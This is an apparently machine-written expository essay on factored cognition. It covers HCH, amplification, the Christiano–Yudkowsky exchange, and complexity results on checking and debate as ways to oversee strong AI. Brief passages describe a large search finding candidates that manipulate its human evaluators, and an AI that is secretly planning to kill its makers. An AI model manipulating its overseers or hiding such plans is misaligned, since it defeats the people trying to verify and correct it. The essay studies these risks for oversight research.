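# Whether hard intellectual problems can be split into small, safe, checkable pieces

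## What it would mean to split a hard problem into safe pieces

Factored cognition is a way of doing difficult intellectual work by splitting it into many small, mostly independent tasks, each done by a person or AI system that sees little of the larger problem. AI safety researchers took up the idea in the 2010s because it bears on how dangerous the most useful AI has to be. An AI that could work out a new theory in physics by itself would probably have to keep track of the whole problem for a long time, make its own plans and decide what to try next. Those abilities would make it dangerous if it were not aligned, that is, if it were not trying to do what its overseers want.

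A limited system is a solver with restricted ability, working time or view of the problem, and its builders rely on the restriction to keep it safe. If a large number of these systems could together do work that transforms science or the economy, those results would not require one powerful AI that plans for itself. But the decisive step may require an integrated solver, which is one person or AI system that holds the whole problem in view while working on it. In that case, developers who want the results have to make the powerful system itself trustworthy.

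Discussions of this hope tend to conflate three claims: that workers can find a solution in pieces, that overseers can verify a solution in pieces without anyone having to grasp all of it, and that the whole is safe if every piece is safe.

Whether a problem can be split, whether its answer can be checked, and whether the work is safe are separate questions. A mathematician may spend years alone on a proof that no team could have found, and a proof assistant (a program, such as Lean, that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language) can then verify it. A government could assemble an economic policy from several hundred separate studies and still have no way to judge the result except to wait and see how the economy grows. A group of limited systems that never solves anything is safe but useless. Ten chemists could each answer one harmless question correctly, and every answer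 could pass inspection, yet whoever combined the answers might have the recipe for a poison.

### What counts as factored cognition

The term "factored cognition" comes from Ought, a non-profit research group that began publishing on the subject in 2018. On its project page, *Factored Cognition*, Ought said it aimed to find out whether people can solve difficult problems by combining small contributions from agents "who don't know the big picture". It later ran experiments on the question with human participants. People have always used decomposition, which means splitting a problem into subtasks whose answers combine into an answer to the whole, but factored cognition adds conditions on the subtasks.

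The pieces have to be small. Ought usually allowed one person fifteen minutes for each. They also have to be self-contained, so that a worker can solve one without knowing what larger problem it serves. A worker on part of a physics problem need not even know that it involves physics. Ought wrote "mostly" context-free, which leaves room to pass down a little context with a question, and that can make the question much easier to answer.

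The hope for safety also depends on the subtasks being checkable, meaning that a person or a trusted program can tell a right answer from a wrong one with acceptable effort. A later tutorial, Ought's *Factored Cognition* (2022), contrasts systems built on steps that people can understand and supervise with systems trained end to end and supervised only on their final results. Small steps help with the first kind of supervision, but a step can be small without being checkable. For example, the question "Is this a promising line of research?" is short, and an experienced scientist may answer it in a minute, but nobody else can tell whether the answer is right.

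These conditions rule out most ordinary ways of dividing up work. An engineer who designs an aircraft's wing knows what it is for, has years of training and can call the people designing the fuselage. On a paid crowdsourcing site, the tasks may be tiny and the workers may not know their purpose, but someone who understands the whole job has usually decided beforehand how to split it. Wikipedia has no such planner, but its editors can spend years getting to know a subject. In parallel computing, the processors only carry out a method that the programmer has already found.

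An AI agent that writes a to-do list and works through it is further from the idea, though it may look closer. The same system writes the list, remembers why each item is on it and can discard it halfway through. It is still an integrated solver, because it keeps the whole problem in view while working through the steps.

Every such scheme needs a coordinator, a person or system that chooses the split, hands out the subtasks and combines the answers. Much of the disagreement is about this role. If the coordinator has to understand the whole problem to split it well, the scheme still depends on the integrated solver it was meant to replace, with the limited workers as assistants.

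### Amplification and HCH

Ought introduced the idea with a thought experiment. You can answer some questions in fifteen minutes with a computer, and you could answer more if you could also delegate up to a hundred tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has fifteen minutes, but runs so fast that its answer comes back at once. This is one step of amplification, which makes a stronger problem-solver by letting a weaker one delegate subtasks to many copies of itself. In the next step, each copy gets a hundred assistants of its own, and so on down. Ought wanted to know what such a tree of people could do, and which tasks, if any, it couldn't do.

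The unlimited version is called HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", an abbreviation that contains itself. Paul Christiano, the researcher behind the amplification proposals, posted a definition in January 2016 and reposted it in November 2018 under his forum name, paulfchristiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*. In it, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without end.

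Whether this ever produces an answer depends on what Hugh does. If he passes on each question unchanged, so does every copy, and nobody does any work. A commenter under the post described a policy that does stop, in which Hugh answers whatever he can and breaks anything else into simpler questions. Given a mathematical conjecture, Hugh might decide that three particular lemmas would be enough to prove it and send each one to a copy, who might ask for smaller lemmas in turn. The copies do not need to know about the conjecture, but Hugh has to see that the three lemmas would be enough, and in real mathematics seeing that is often most of the work.

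A smaller problem, from the mathematical programming puzzle website Project Euler, shows where the context goes. It asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Order does not count, so five can be written in six ways: 1+1+1+1+1, 2+1+1+1, 2+2+1, 3+1+1, 3+2 and 4+1. *Counting Summations*, a page in the online solutions archive All Euler problems, gives the answer for 100 as 190,569,291, which is too many for anyone to list in fifteen minutes.

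Hugh can sort the sums by their largest number. If the largest is 60, the other numbers must add up to 40, and none of them can be larger than 60. So he asks one copy, "In how many ways can you write 40 using positive integers no larger than 60, if 40 by itself counts as a way?" He asks a similar question for each possible largest number from 99 down to 1, which takes 99 of his hundred allowed questions, and adds up the answers. Each copy does the same with its smaller number, until the questions become trivial, such as how many ways there are to write 99 using only ones. In the small case, the largest number can be 4, 3, 2 or 1, and the answers are 1, 2, 2 and 1, which add up to the correct total of 6.

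The copy with the question about 40 and 60 doesn't need to know about 100, and neither does a worker who only adds up a column of 99 figures. Both subtasks are self-contained and easy to check. Hugh, however, had to notice that "at least two" excludes 100 by itself, and so start at 99, and he had to add the words "no larger than 60". If he left out such a limit when solving the same problem for five, he would ask for the number of ways to write 1, 2, 3 and 4, get the answers 1, 2, 3 and 5, and report a total of 11. That total is wrong because 3+2, for example, is counted once under 3 and again under 2. Checking the workers would not reveal the mistake, because all four of their answers are correct.

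Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, which compares ways of arranging such trees, warns that the whole can fail even if each worker does their part well and no step looks like an error up close, because nobody is in a position to see the whole. Ought suggested letting workers call up a record of the entire tree and send out questions about it, but conceded that reasoning about a large tree in small pieces may be hard for the same reasons that made the original problem hard.

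### What the pieces cost

Hugh's tree gets the right number but takes an absurd amount of work. If the copies keep splitting until each remaining question has only one possible sum behind it, the tree ends in 190,569,291 answers, one for every sum it is counting. Varley's short program for the same puzzle, in *Counting Summations*, keeps a table of running totals instead. It first allows sums made only of 1s, then also allows 2s, then 3s, and so on up to 100, updating the totals each time. This takes 5,050 additions, and the program then subtracts one because 100 by itself doesn't count as a sum.

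The tree is slow because the same questions recur in different branches. It contains fewer than ten thousand distinct questions, so a shared store of answers, which Ought proposed, would remove nearly all the work. Each addition in Varley's program is also about as small and self-contained as a task can be, since it only adds one table entry to another. A person who had never heard of the puzzle could do any of these additions, but someone had to think of the table.

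The same difference between carrying out a method and thinking of one recurs throughout the subject. Ought noted that a tree of workers can in principle run any computation, provided they can pass each other labels that stand for large pieces of data. So enough workers, each with fifteen minutes, can do whatever a computer can do by a known method. It is still an open question whether workers who each see so little of the problem can come up with the method.

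Nobody can run HCH, and even modest versions are huge. A reader of the 2018 post asked what a tree with ten levels might achieve if each person had ten questions and one day to think. That tree would take about a billion person-days, or three million years of work. paulfchristiano guessed that it could roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if workers could pass such labels, but added that most people were less optimistic. The reader doubted this because one day is not enough to become fluent in calculus. Since each person has only a day, the understanding of general relativity would have to be spread over many people, none of whom understood the theory themselves.

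In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed a way to get the benefit of a large tree of subquestions without running it. A human expert receives a question, puts subquestions to copies of an AI model, reads the replies and writes an answer. The model then learns to produce that answer directly. At first its replies are useless and the human does everything. Once the model can answer simple questions, the human can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which the model then learns to answer too. The human's role gradually shifts towards coordinating the copies. If all goes well, the model eventually approximates an enormous team of copies of the expert, although each question is only ever split one level deep.

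The researchers tested this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the human. The model learned nearly as fast as one trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while direct training needed tens of millions of solved questions. This is decent evidence that the training loop is stable. But the researchers chose tasks with known decompositions, so, as they pointed out, the results are no evidence that anyone can split an interesting problem.

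Their method uses the small pieces to provide a training signal. The finished model does not keep the tree of subproblems. It may solve problems quite differently from the human who split them, and may treat a problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues counted this as an advantage, since solving the parts independently "can be much less efficient than considering the problem holistically". That may be true, but the result is one strong system rather than many limited ones, so the case for trusting it has to be based on how it was trained.

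### How strong a claim

People who say that hard problems split can mean at least three things, and the evidence that would count against them differs.

The strongest version of the claim is that every hard problem can be split. A single exception would refute it, and contrived exceptions are easy to invent. For example, if a woman can recall a certain fact only after listening to an hour of music in one sitting, no copy of her that works for only fifteen minutes can supply it. Refuting this version matters little, because no plan for AI needs every problem to split.

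A more useful version of the claim is that enough important hard problems can be split for limited systems to do the work that would otherwise tempt someone to build a powerful planner. A single failure is little evidence against this, especially if the workers were few or new to the method. Stronger evidence would be repeated failures in the areas that matter most, such as finding a new scientific concept, by practised coordinators with large budgets, on problems that one person with time to think had solved. Success on problems whose split was known beforehand would add little support for the claim.

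The most demanding version in practice requires that enough important problems can be split without using far more resources than an integrated solver. Using twice as much would probably be tolerable. It would be more damaging if the gap widened as problems got harder, like the one between Hugh's tree and Varley's table, and no store of answers or training method could close it. The pieces might then work but still prevent nothing, because a developer in a hurry would build the integrated solver anyway.

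This last version is especially hard to reconcile with safety. In his post on HCH, paulfchristiano observed that making the human in the tree more guarded makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect that human's interests. He did not know whether a prudent person could get both capability and safety.

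## The case for small pieces and the case for one mind

Nobody thinks about a problem for a year without stopping. A physicist tries a calculation, finds that it goes wrong, goes home, and starts again the next morning from what she remembers and what she wrote down. If she can pick up her own work from notes, perhaps someone else could too. The case for small pieces needs three premises:

1. Long thinking consists of short steps.
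2. A worker can hand each step to somebody else with a short note.
3. Enough short steps by enough workers will reach whatever one person could reach by thinking for a long time.

Few people dispute that long thinking happens in short steps, but they disagree, mostly about the notes passed between steps. In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that the approach did not work as it stood. He printed Christiano's replies defending it between his own paragraphs, and the argument continued in the comments.

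One commenter under Yudkowsky's post doubted that short-lived workers could figure out how to upload a human mind to a computer, which would take a good scientist at least a year of reasoning. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists, working for a week each, one after another, could really not match one scientist working for a year. The work can be divided at every level. Different people can consider different approaches to the problem. Evaluating an approach involves looking at many constraints and building models, building a model involves comparing hypotheses, and testing a hypothesis involves going through many observations.

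The 100,000 scientists would together put in about 1,900 years of work to match one year, so Christiano was allowing for a lot of waste. He also thought that an AI only ten times slower than its rivals would be "almost totally doomed". These views are compatible because a model trained to imitate the tree can be fast even if the tree itself is too slow to compete.

Even with perfect notes, the workers may get no further than one person could by thinking for a long time. Yudkowsky made this point with the game of Go. AlphaGo improved by searching ahead from a position and training its network to predict the search's results, which made the next search better. The rules of Go determine who wins, so there was always an outside standard for judging its play. He then imagined a network whose moves improve the longer it runs, but only up to a limit. A second network trained to imitate the long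 run would never pass that limit, because nothing outside the network would show which moves are better. Christiano agreed that amplification cannot beat letting a person think for as long as they like. But he expected that people, even with little time each, would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions humanity faces, which is a large assumption that splitting the work does not support.

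Yudkowsky wrote that he would hardly know how to continue if Christiano found it obvious that the pieces would add up. Christiano did not consider the matter settled, and suggested that they "actually run the experiment". He thought they disagreed about "the decomposability of cognitive work", and hoped to find simple tasks on which they expected different results.

### A day to learn algebra

Yudkowsky's challenge was to explain how a group of copies of one smart person who knows only arithmetic could ever invent Hessian-free optimization. Each copy works for a single day and could understand algebra by the end of it.

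Training a neural network means adjusting many numbers to reduce its errors. A program can choose better adjustments by using the Hessian, a table of how the slope of the error changes as those numbers change. For a million numbers, this table would have a trillion entries, so Hessian-free optimization never writes it out and calculates only the result of multiplying it by one list of numbers at a time.

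Yudkowsky admitted that the example was slightly out of date, since engineers no longer used the method. He chose it because he knew of no everyday comparison, like acceleration for a second derivative, that would explain it well enough for someone to build with it. Even if a good comparison existed, a person who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to think of it. The limit of one day came from Christiano's plan as Yudkowsky understood it. The model would learn from many examples of people's work, and nobody could collect enough of them if each person had to work for a month.

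Either some worker comes to understand the new idea, which seems impossible in a day for someone who needs the whole day to learn algebra, or the workers carry out the steps of a larger program that none of them understands. Yudkowsky compared such a worker to an immortal dog trained to operate a computer. He also borrowed the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man in a room who knows no Chinese but follows written rules for producing it. The room as a whole may understand Chinese, but the man can't use it to order the dinner he wants. Similarly, workers who don't understand what the program is doing can't steer it, which is one reason Yudkowsky denied that a system of well-meaning parts must be well-meaning as a whole.

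Blind execution also requires someone to have written the program. If the workers are running an AI by hand, they need a design for an AI that can invent new mathematics and a way to know that it is safe. They would have to solve the problem that factored cognition was supposed to avoid.

### Textbooks and scattered theories

One reply is that workers can write things down. No human lives long enough to rediscover mathematics alone either, so each generation learns from the textbooks earlier ones left. The first copies could write notes on algebra, and later copies could improve them until a newcomer could learn algebra in a morning and spend the afternoon on something new.

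How far this gets depends on how long each worker has. The commenter who had raised the problem of uploading a mind accepted Christiano's example of scientists with a week each. Each scientist might need a day or two to absorb what others had found and could spend the rest of the week adding to it. But the commenter did not believe that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, even though the ten million would have about ten thousand times as much time in total. Progress stops when catching up takes all of a worker's time, and better textbooks only delay that point. The commenter thought that ten-minute scientists could get further only as "human transistors", each passing on signals without knowing what they meant.

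The challenge is therefore weaker if the workers start out knowing more. A current language model learned calculus during training and has probably read about Hessian-free optimization too. But no model can learn in advance a concept that nobody has thought of yet, and the same difficulty returns if that concept takes longer to understand than the time a worker has. Giving each worker more knowledge and time would help, but it would also make each worker a less limited system.

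Christiano also replied that no single worker has to keep the whole theory in mind. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, he described workers passing around a theory defined by two conditions, with one person representing the first condition and another representing the second. He argued that people can divide among themselves anything they can state formally, and that intuition mainly helps them reach conclusions faster that they could also reach by formal steps.

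The Hessian is a good test of this. Suppose one group of workers looks after the table. Someone elsewhere needs to know only that the group returns a list of numbers for each list he sends, and that he is looking for the list that makes it return a certain target. That is close to ordinary algebra, and the real method also uses the table in this way. He doesn't understand the theory, but he knows what he is looking for and can tell when he has found it. Christiano suggested judging such cases by whether the group can use its scattered knowledge to answer the questions that a long-lived expert could answer.

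I think this is a good reply to the claim that workers must understand either everything or nothing. It shows how a group might use calculus, but Yudkowsky had asked how the group would invent something.

Christiano argued that a group can invent things by replacing a stroke of insight with a search, in which some workers propose many candidates and others evaluate them. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, a forum post, presents a hard case: the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was famous for sudden insights he could not explain. Someone gave him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as the numbers to its right, and the puzzle is to find that house's number and n.

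The answer is house 204 on a street of 288, and a tree of workers could find it easily. The two sides balance exactly when the sum of all the house numbers is the square of the special house's number. There are 451 possible streets, so 451 workers could each check whether one street's total is a square. But Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction (fractions nested inside fractions) that solved the whole class of such puzzles. To match him, the workers would have to search for a general rule. If they also tried shorter streets, they would get houses 1, 6, 35 and 204, and one of them might notice that each number is six times the previous one minus the one before that. The search could plausibly succeed here, but if a problem needed a deeper idea, nobody would know which candidates to list.

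A powerful search may turn up a candidate that fools the people evaluating it. Yudkowsky expected that a large enough tree, searching for whatever won its workers' approval, would find ways to manipulate them. Christiano agreed that this kind of search would lead "back to square one". So a group can safely invent things by searching only if it can check even unusually persuasive candidates in pieces.

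Skills that people acquire through long practice are even harder. Christiano granted that a scientist may be able to use her training only when she holds an entire hypothesis in her head. If so, short questions will never draw on that training, and the tree would have to learn the skill again from scratch. He thought the important question was whether it would eventually succeed.

### Choosing the split

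In all these examples, somebody has already decided what the workers should do. For example, someone had to realise that it was enough to know what the Hessian does to one list of numbers at a time, and that insight was most of the invention. Critics of factored cognition argue that choosing the split is usually the hard part, so the coordinator has to be a single solver that works on the whole problem.

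The coordinator could delegate the choice by asking a worker, "What would be the most useful question to ask about this problem?" But useful questions often come from the answers to earlier ones. A chemist who finds that a reaction works only in old flasks will next ask about the glass, a question nobody would have listed at the start. She may have to alternate between asking and answering thousands of times, while a coordinator with fifteen minutes can do so only a few times.

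If each answer improves a person's understanding of a problem by one per cent, a thousand answers improve it about 21,000-fold. A coordinator who has time for only twenty answers, each improving her understanding by ten per cent, ends up with less than a sevenfold improvement. These numbers are invented, and one very good answer from a large tree might be worth far more than ten per cent. But if understanding compounds in this way, a few excellent answers may be a poor substitute for many rounds of thought.

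A commenter under Yudkowsky's post objected that workers in different branches might not learn from each other's discoveries. A Go player who discovers a weakness while considering one move may judge all the other moves differently. If a separate worker considers each move, the discovery stays in one branch. Christiano replied that a worker can consult a fresh copy of the other branch, and that the extra work doesn't matter in a tree that nobody has to run in full. The commenter still feared that in science there would be too much to pass on, and that each scientist might spend her whole week catching up on earlier work, with no time left to add anything.

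People also come to understand problems by decomposition, which is a good reply to the idea that finding the split takes some special kind of thought. To multiply 16 by 13 in your head, you probably work out 16 times 10 and 16 times 3, then add 160 and 48. You came up with those smaller questions yourself, and doing so was itself a short step. Harder thinking may be much the same, with many failed attempts at a split along the way.

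If so, the premise that long thinking consists of short steps still holds. The premise about notes is more doubtful, because a person who works alone remembers why her failed splits failed and has a sense of which ideas are promising. A stranger who receives only the latest question lacks both. So an integrated solver may also work by decomposition and still do something that separate workers can't. Checking is easier in this respect, since someone who already has a solution can choose the split with hindsight.

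### One piece that won't split

If a goal such as making a powerful AI safe depends on solving a hundred subproblems, a strategy that relies on splitting all of them will fail if there is even one that nobody can split. If the hundred problems were unrelated, failing on one would matter little. Even if each subproblem has a 99 per cent chance of being splittable, and the chances are independent, there is only about a 37 per cent chance that all hundred can be split.

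This is a serious objection to relying on factored cognition alone. It is weaker if there are several routes to the goal, or if the developers can give the stubborn subproblem to a human expert. They could also let an integrated solver work on that one piece, but they would need some other reason to trust the solver. If that piece is the decisive insight, splitting up the rest of the problem has gained them little.

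Critics also point to ordinary companies. Assembly-line workers can do their jobs knowing little about the product, but people who design something new usually have to keep explaining things to one another. If a phone's battery gets too hot, the best solution may be to change the phone's software, and a battery specialist who knows nothing about that software won't suggest it. Replacing ten engineers on such a project with a hundred people who each work a tenth as long would probably ruin it.

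Defenders reply that many institutional failures come from conflicting interests. Managers compete for budgets, employees take credit for other people's work, and departments hide their mistakes. Copies of one person who all want the same thing would have much less reason to do this. Many economic models also explain organisations' inefficiency by assuming that their members want different things, so evidence from companies may not apply to a tree of copies. Training one copy to work carefully with the others would also train them all.

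It is unclear how much of the problem this removes. Even people who share a goal often don't know how much their requests burden one another, which is one reason prices can be useful inside a friendly group. Well-meaning workers may also pass on a claim because it sounds urgent or convincing. In a very large tree, the claims that reach the top could be the ones workers most readily repeat, whether or not they are true. Shared interests would make a tree of copies better than a quarrelsome company, but they wouldn't give the battery specialist any knowledge of software.

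### "Safely weak systems"

Researchers also disagree more broadly about whether any limited system can do important enough work. In November 2021, Shah and Yudkowsky discussed a suggestion by the researcher Richard Ngo that AI systems might help make later AI safe without making long-term plans in the real world. Yudkowsky thought that asking "safely weak systems" to do work powerful enough to save the world was almost always like asking for "nonwet water". In his view, the danger comes from the power of the work, whatever method the system uses.

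Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected a more gradual change. He thought AI systems would rely on rules of thumb that slowly became less shallow, and that precautions could raise the level of intelligence at which a system became deadly. There might then be a period when AI was capable enough to help but not yet capable enough to destroy its makers. As Shah understood him, Yudkowsky expected a sharper break between rules of thumb and real planning.

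Yudkowsky asked for concrete examples. He suspected that optimists imagine an AI that designs molecular machines when they consider how useful a helpful AI would be, but one that gives a mathematician a hint when they consider how safe it would be. Shah proposed an AI that inspects another neural network and labels its parts in terms people can understand. The AI might also rewrite the network as a readable program, or search for inputs that make the network behave badly, which developers could use to retrain the network.

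Yudkowsky thought these research ideas were reasonable but would not be enough. He thought better tools for looking inside an AI might only give people stronger evidence that it was planning to kill them, without showing them how to stop it. Shah pointed out that retraining does change the system. By then they had found that they disagreed more about how hard it is to make an AI safe than about whether such tools were possible.

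The exchange doesn't settle whether a group of limited systems can do very strong work. Shah's examples are narrow tools, and a narrow tool can still need a wide view of its subject. But Yudkowsky's demand for concrete cases is helpful, because people then have to judge whether the same task is both useful and safe.

### What each side expects

In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, Christiano wrote that he thought there was a good chance that people with moderate training could learn to break a task like designing Hessian-free optimization into tiny pieces without becoming human transistors. He expected good but incomplete demonstrations within one or two years. For example, people might at first do parts of the reasoning in the ordinary way, and break a part into small steps only if someone challenged it.

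Two years later, a reader asked whether this had happened. Christiano said he was happy with the progress overall, but it was "much slower than I had hoped", even on easier questions. He had mostly changed his mind about people, institutions and getting things done, and he accepted that others might draw a different lesson. The slow progress is some evidence against his view of decomposition, but research can be slow for many reasons.

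Yudkowsky was not sure that people with an IQ of 90 and one day each would ever invent fire or the wheel. The two views also lead to different expectations about the kinds of evidence that researchers have gathered since, or could look for in the past:

| Evidence | If small pieces are enough | If the decisive step needs one mind |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity theory | A weak judge can reach answers far beyond its own ability through small steps. | The results assume that a powerful solver has already found the answer. |
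| Experiments with people | Practised groups solve problems that no member could solve in the time allowed. | Workers spend their time catching up, and success comes when one person grasps the whole problem. |
| Experiments with language models | Splitting helps even when the models have to find the split themselves, and helps more on harder problems. | Splitting helps mainly when researchers supply the split. Otherwise, one model with more time does as well. |
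| Mathematics | Major proofs grow out of small contributions by people who don't know the overall plan. | One person or a small group finds the central idea, and others fill in or check the details. |
| Engineering | Teams can build new kinds of systems while knowing little about each other's parts. | Projects need people who understand several parts at once, and many failures occur where the parts meet. |

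## What complexity theory says about solving and checking in small steps

Everything a computer can do splits into trivial steps. In 1936, the British mathematician Alan Turing analysed computation by imagining a clerk with a pencil and squared paper. At each step, the clerk looks at a symbol and follows a fixed table of rules, which may tell him to write a new symbol and move to a neighbouring square. Turing argued that such steps are enough for any calculation that follows definite rules. The clerk could stop halfway and leave a short note that would let anyone else continue.

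This doesn't prove that small pieces are enough, because it applies to too many things. A large language model, for example, produces each word through billions of multiplications and additions. The model isn't a limited system just because a schoolchild could do or check any one of them.

Turing's argument also leaves open how many steps a problem takes, whether some steps have to wait for others, and who writes the table of rules. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require, helps a lot with the first two questions but much less with the third.

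### Finding and checking

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Suppose your boss at Meta asks you to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. If someone hands you a list of 300 names, checking it is easy. The list contains 44,850 pairs, and you could give each pair to a different worker, who only has to look up whether those two users are friends and doesn't need to know why you are asking.

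You could also split the search for the list into self-contained, checkable subtasks by giving each worker one possible group of 300 to test. But if Facebook has three billion users, the number of possible groups has more than 2,200 digits. You could try to build large groups from smaller ones, but Fortnow writes that nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups.

Computer scientists call a method fast if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve fast. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a solution that a computer can check fast. The general version of the friends problem, where the size of the group can grow with the network, is in NP. It is also one of the hardest problems in NP, in the sense that a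 fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP.

Nobody has proved that P and NP are different. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) said he was 96 per cent confident that they are. If he is right, some problems have solutions that are easy to check in pieces, but no general method can solve those problems fast.

But this doesn't favor an integrated solver, because if a problem has no fast method, a single powerful AI doesn't have one either. P and NP distinguish finding a solution from checking one, while the dispute about factored cognition is over who can find it.

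Beliefs about how many steps a problem needs can also be wrong. 3-SAT, a famous problem in NP, is to decide whether switches can be set on or off to meet a list of conditions, each involving three switches. In 1999, two computer scientists proposed that any method for 3-SAT takes exponential time, so that adding some fixed number of switches always doubles the work. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof in October 2026.

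The new method is of no practical use. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the method's details that it tries every combination unless the number of switches and conditions reaches 2<sup>131071</sup>, which has more than 39,000 digits. So a theorem about how the work grows may be irrelevant to any problem small enough for a computer to store. Likewise, a problem that is hopeless in general can be easy in the cases people care about.

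### Steps that have to wait

More workers help only if they can work at the same time. One person adding up 1,024 numbers has to do 1,023 additions one after another. With 512 people, each can add one pair in the first round, 256 of them can add those results in pairs in the second, and so on until they have the total after ten rounds.

NC is the class of problems that many processors working in parallel can solve very quickly. The number of processors may grow as a power of the input's size, but the time may grow only as a power of the logarithm of that size, which increases very slowly. Every problem in NC is also in P, because one computer can do all the processors' work in turn. Nobody knows whether every problem in P is also in NC.

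A host goes down a list of 1,000 acquaintances in order, inviting each person who hasn't quarrelled with anyone already invited. One worker can quickly find out whether she invites the last person by following her down the list. A thousand workers don't seem to be able to do it much faster, because each decision may depend on earlier ones, which depend on still earlier ones.

If each person has quarrelled only with the people just before and after him on the list, the host can use a shortcut and invite everyone in an odd-numbered place, and nobody has to wait. But nobody knows a shortcut for an arbitrary pattern of quarrels, and there is good reason to doubt that one exists, because the host's problem is P-complete. This means that a computer can translate every other problem in P into it, using a translation that is itself easy to divide among processors. A dramatic speed-up for the guest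 list would therefore give one for every problem in P.

The difficulty depends on what the host wants. Suppose she would accept any list on which nobody has quarrelled with anyone else and to which she can't add another person without including a quarrel. Then everyone can draw a random number. She simultaneously invites everyone whose number is lower than the numbers of all the people they have quarrelled with. The people they have quarrelled with drop out, and the rest draw again. The number of rounds usually grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. So even if a problem appears inherently sequential, a similar problem may split well, although somebody has to notice that solving the similar problem would be enough.

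Most real tasks combine work that must be done in sequence with work that can be shared. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl made the argument now known as Amdahl's law. If a fraction *s* of a task must be done in sequence and *N* workers share the rest equally, they finish 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*) times as fast as one worker would. If a project would take one person 100 days, and ten days of that work can't be divided, ten workers finish in 19 days, a hundred in 10.9 days and a thousand in just under 10.1. No number of workers can finish more than ten times as fast as one person, because the ten days of undivided work remain.

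The formula overstates the speedup because it ignores the time spent handing out work and collecting it. But it also assumes that the project stays the same size. The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems. With the same ten days of sequential work and then 90 days of shared work, a hundred people could finish a project that would take one person 9,010 days, about 90 times as fast.

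In factored cognition, the sequential part includes whatever the coordinator has to do between rounds, such as reading one set of answers before deciding what to ask next. If this work takes ten days regardless of the project's size, Gustafson's point applies. But if the coordinator needs longer to understand a harder problem, adding workers will soon stop helping.

Even a completely sequential problem doesn't need one worker to do all of it. A thousand workers could take turns on the guest list, each deciding about one person and passing on the names on it so far. They would save no time, but each would have only a tiny task. This resembles Christiano's example of scientists who work for a week each, one after another, except that here a short note contains everything the next worker needs.

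Checking the finished guest list is also much easier to divide than making it. Each worker takes one person, looks at those earlier in the order with whom that person has quarrelled, and confirms that the person is on the list exactly when none of them are. All thousand workers can do this at the same time. If the list has any mistakes, the check will fail for the first person wrongly included or left out.

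### How a debate reaches a hard answer

Debate is a method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides after seeing a small part of the argument. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems to win such debates. Their central claim was that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the best way to win is to tell the truth, even about questions that the judge couldn't answer alone.

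For example, let *x* and *y* each be 0 or 1, and consider the statement "for every *x* there is a *y* that differs from it". A tree of workers would check this by taking *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 separately, then trying both values of *y* for each. This leaves four comparisons at the bottom of the tree, each between two digits.

In a debate, Alice says that the statement is true and Bob says that it is false. Because the statement is about every *x*, Bob can choose the *x* he thinks will cause trouble. Alice then chooses *y*. If Bob picks 1, Alice picks 0, and the judge only has to check that 1 and 0 are different. Alice can also answer 0 with 1, so she can always win.

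Reversing the order gives the statement "there is a *y* that differs from every *x*", which is false even though the four comparisons at the bottom of the tree are the same. Alice now has to choose *y* first, so Bob can pick the same digit. If both pick 1, the judge sees that the digits are equal, and Bob wins.

With a hundred variables instead of two, the tree has about 10<sup>30</sup> comparisons at the bottom. A billion computers, each making a billion comparisons per second, would need 40,000 years to make them all. The debate takes a hundred moves, and the judge still checks only one comparison at the end.

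Problems of this kind belong to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve given unlimited time and memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. One computer could work through the 10<sup>30</sup> cases in turn, since it only needs to remember its place in the tree and a few results along the way. Every problem in PSPACE can also be turned into a statement of this form. Irving and colleagues concluded that debate can settle any question in PSPACE, provided that both sides play perfectly. A judge working alone can settle only questions in P, and a judge who is shown a solution by one system can settle only questions in NP.

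They also noted that amplification reaches PSPACE, because each person in the tree can take one variable and ask two copies about the rest, one for each value the variable could have. The tree needs an enormous number of people, while a debate follows a single path through it. A debate about the sums that make 100 would follow one path through Hugh's tree.

Irving and colleagues also described a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to some limit. There are six below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven, with four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob knows the first count is right, so he challenges the second. Alice now says there is one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the second of these counts, and she says that one of 12 and 13 is prime and one of 14 and 15 is. When he challenges the claim about 14 and 15, she has to name a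 number, and says 15 is prime. The judge notices that 15 is 3 times 5, and Bob wins.

The judge only had to add a few small numbers and test one number for primality. If the limit had 100 digits, the debate would take about 330 rounds, because each round halves the range. The same method works for a long simulation. Alice gives the state at the end and in the middle, Bob chooses the half that contains a mistake, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single step.

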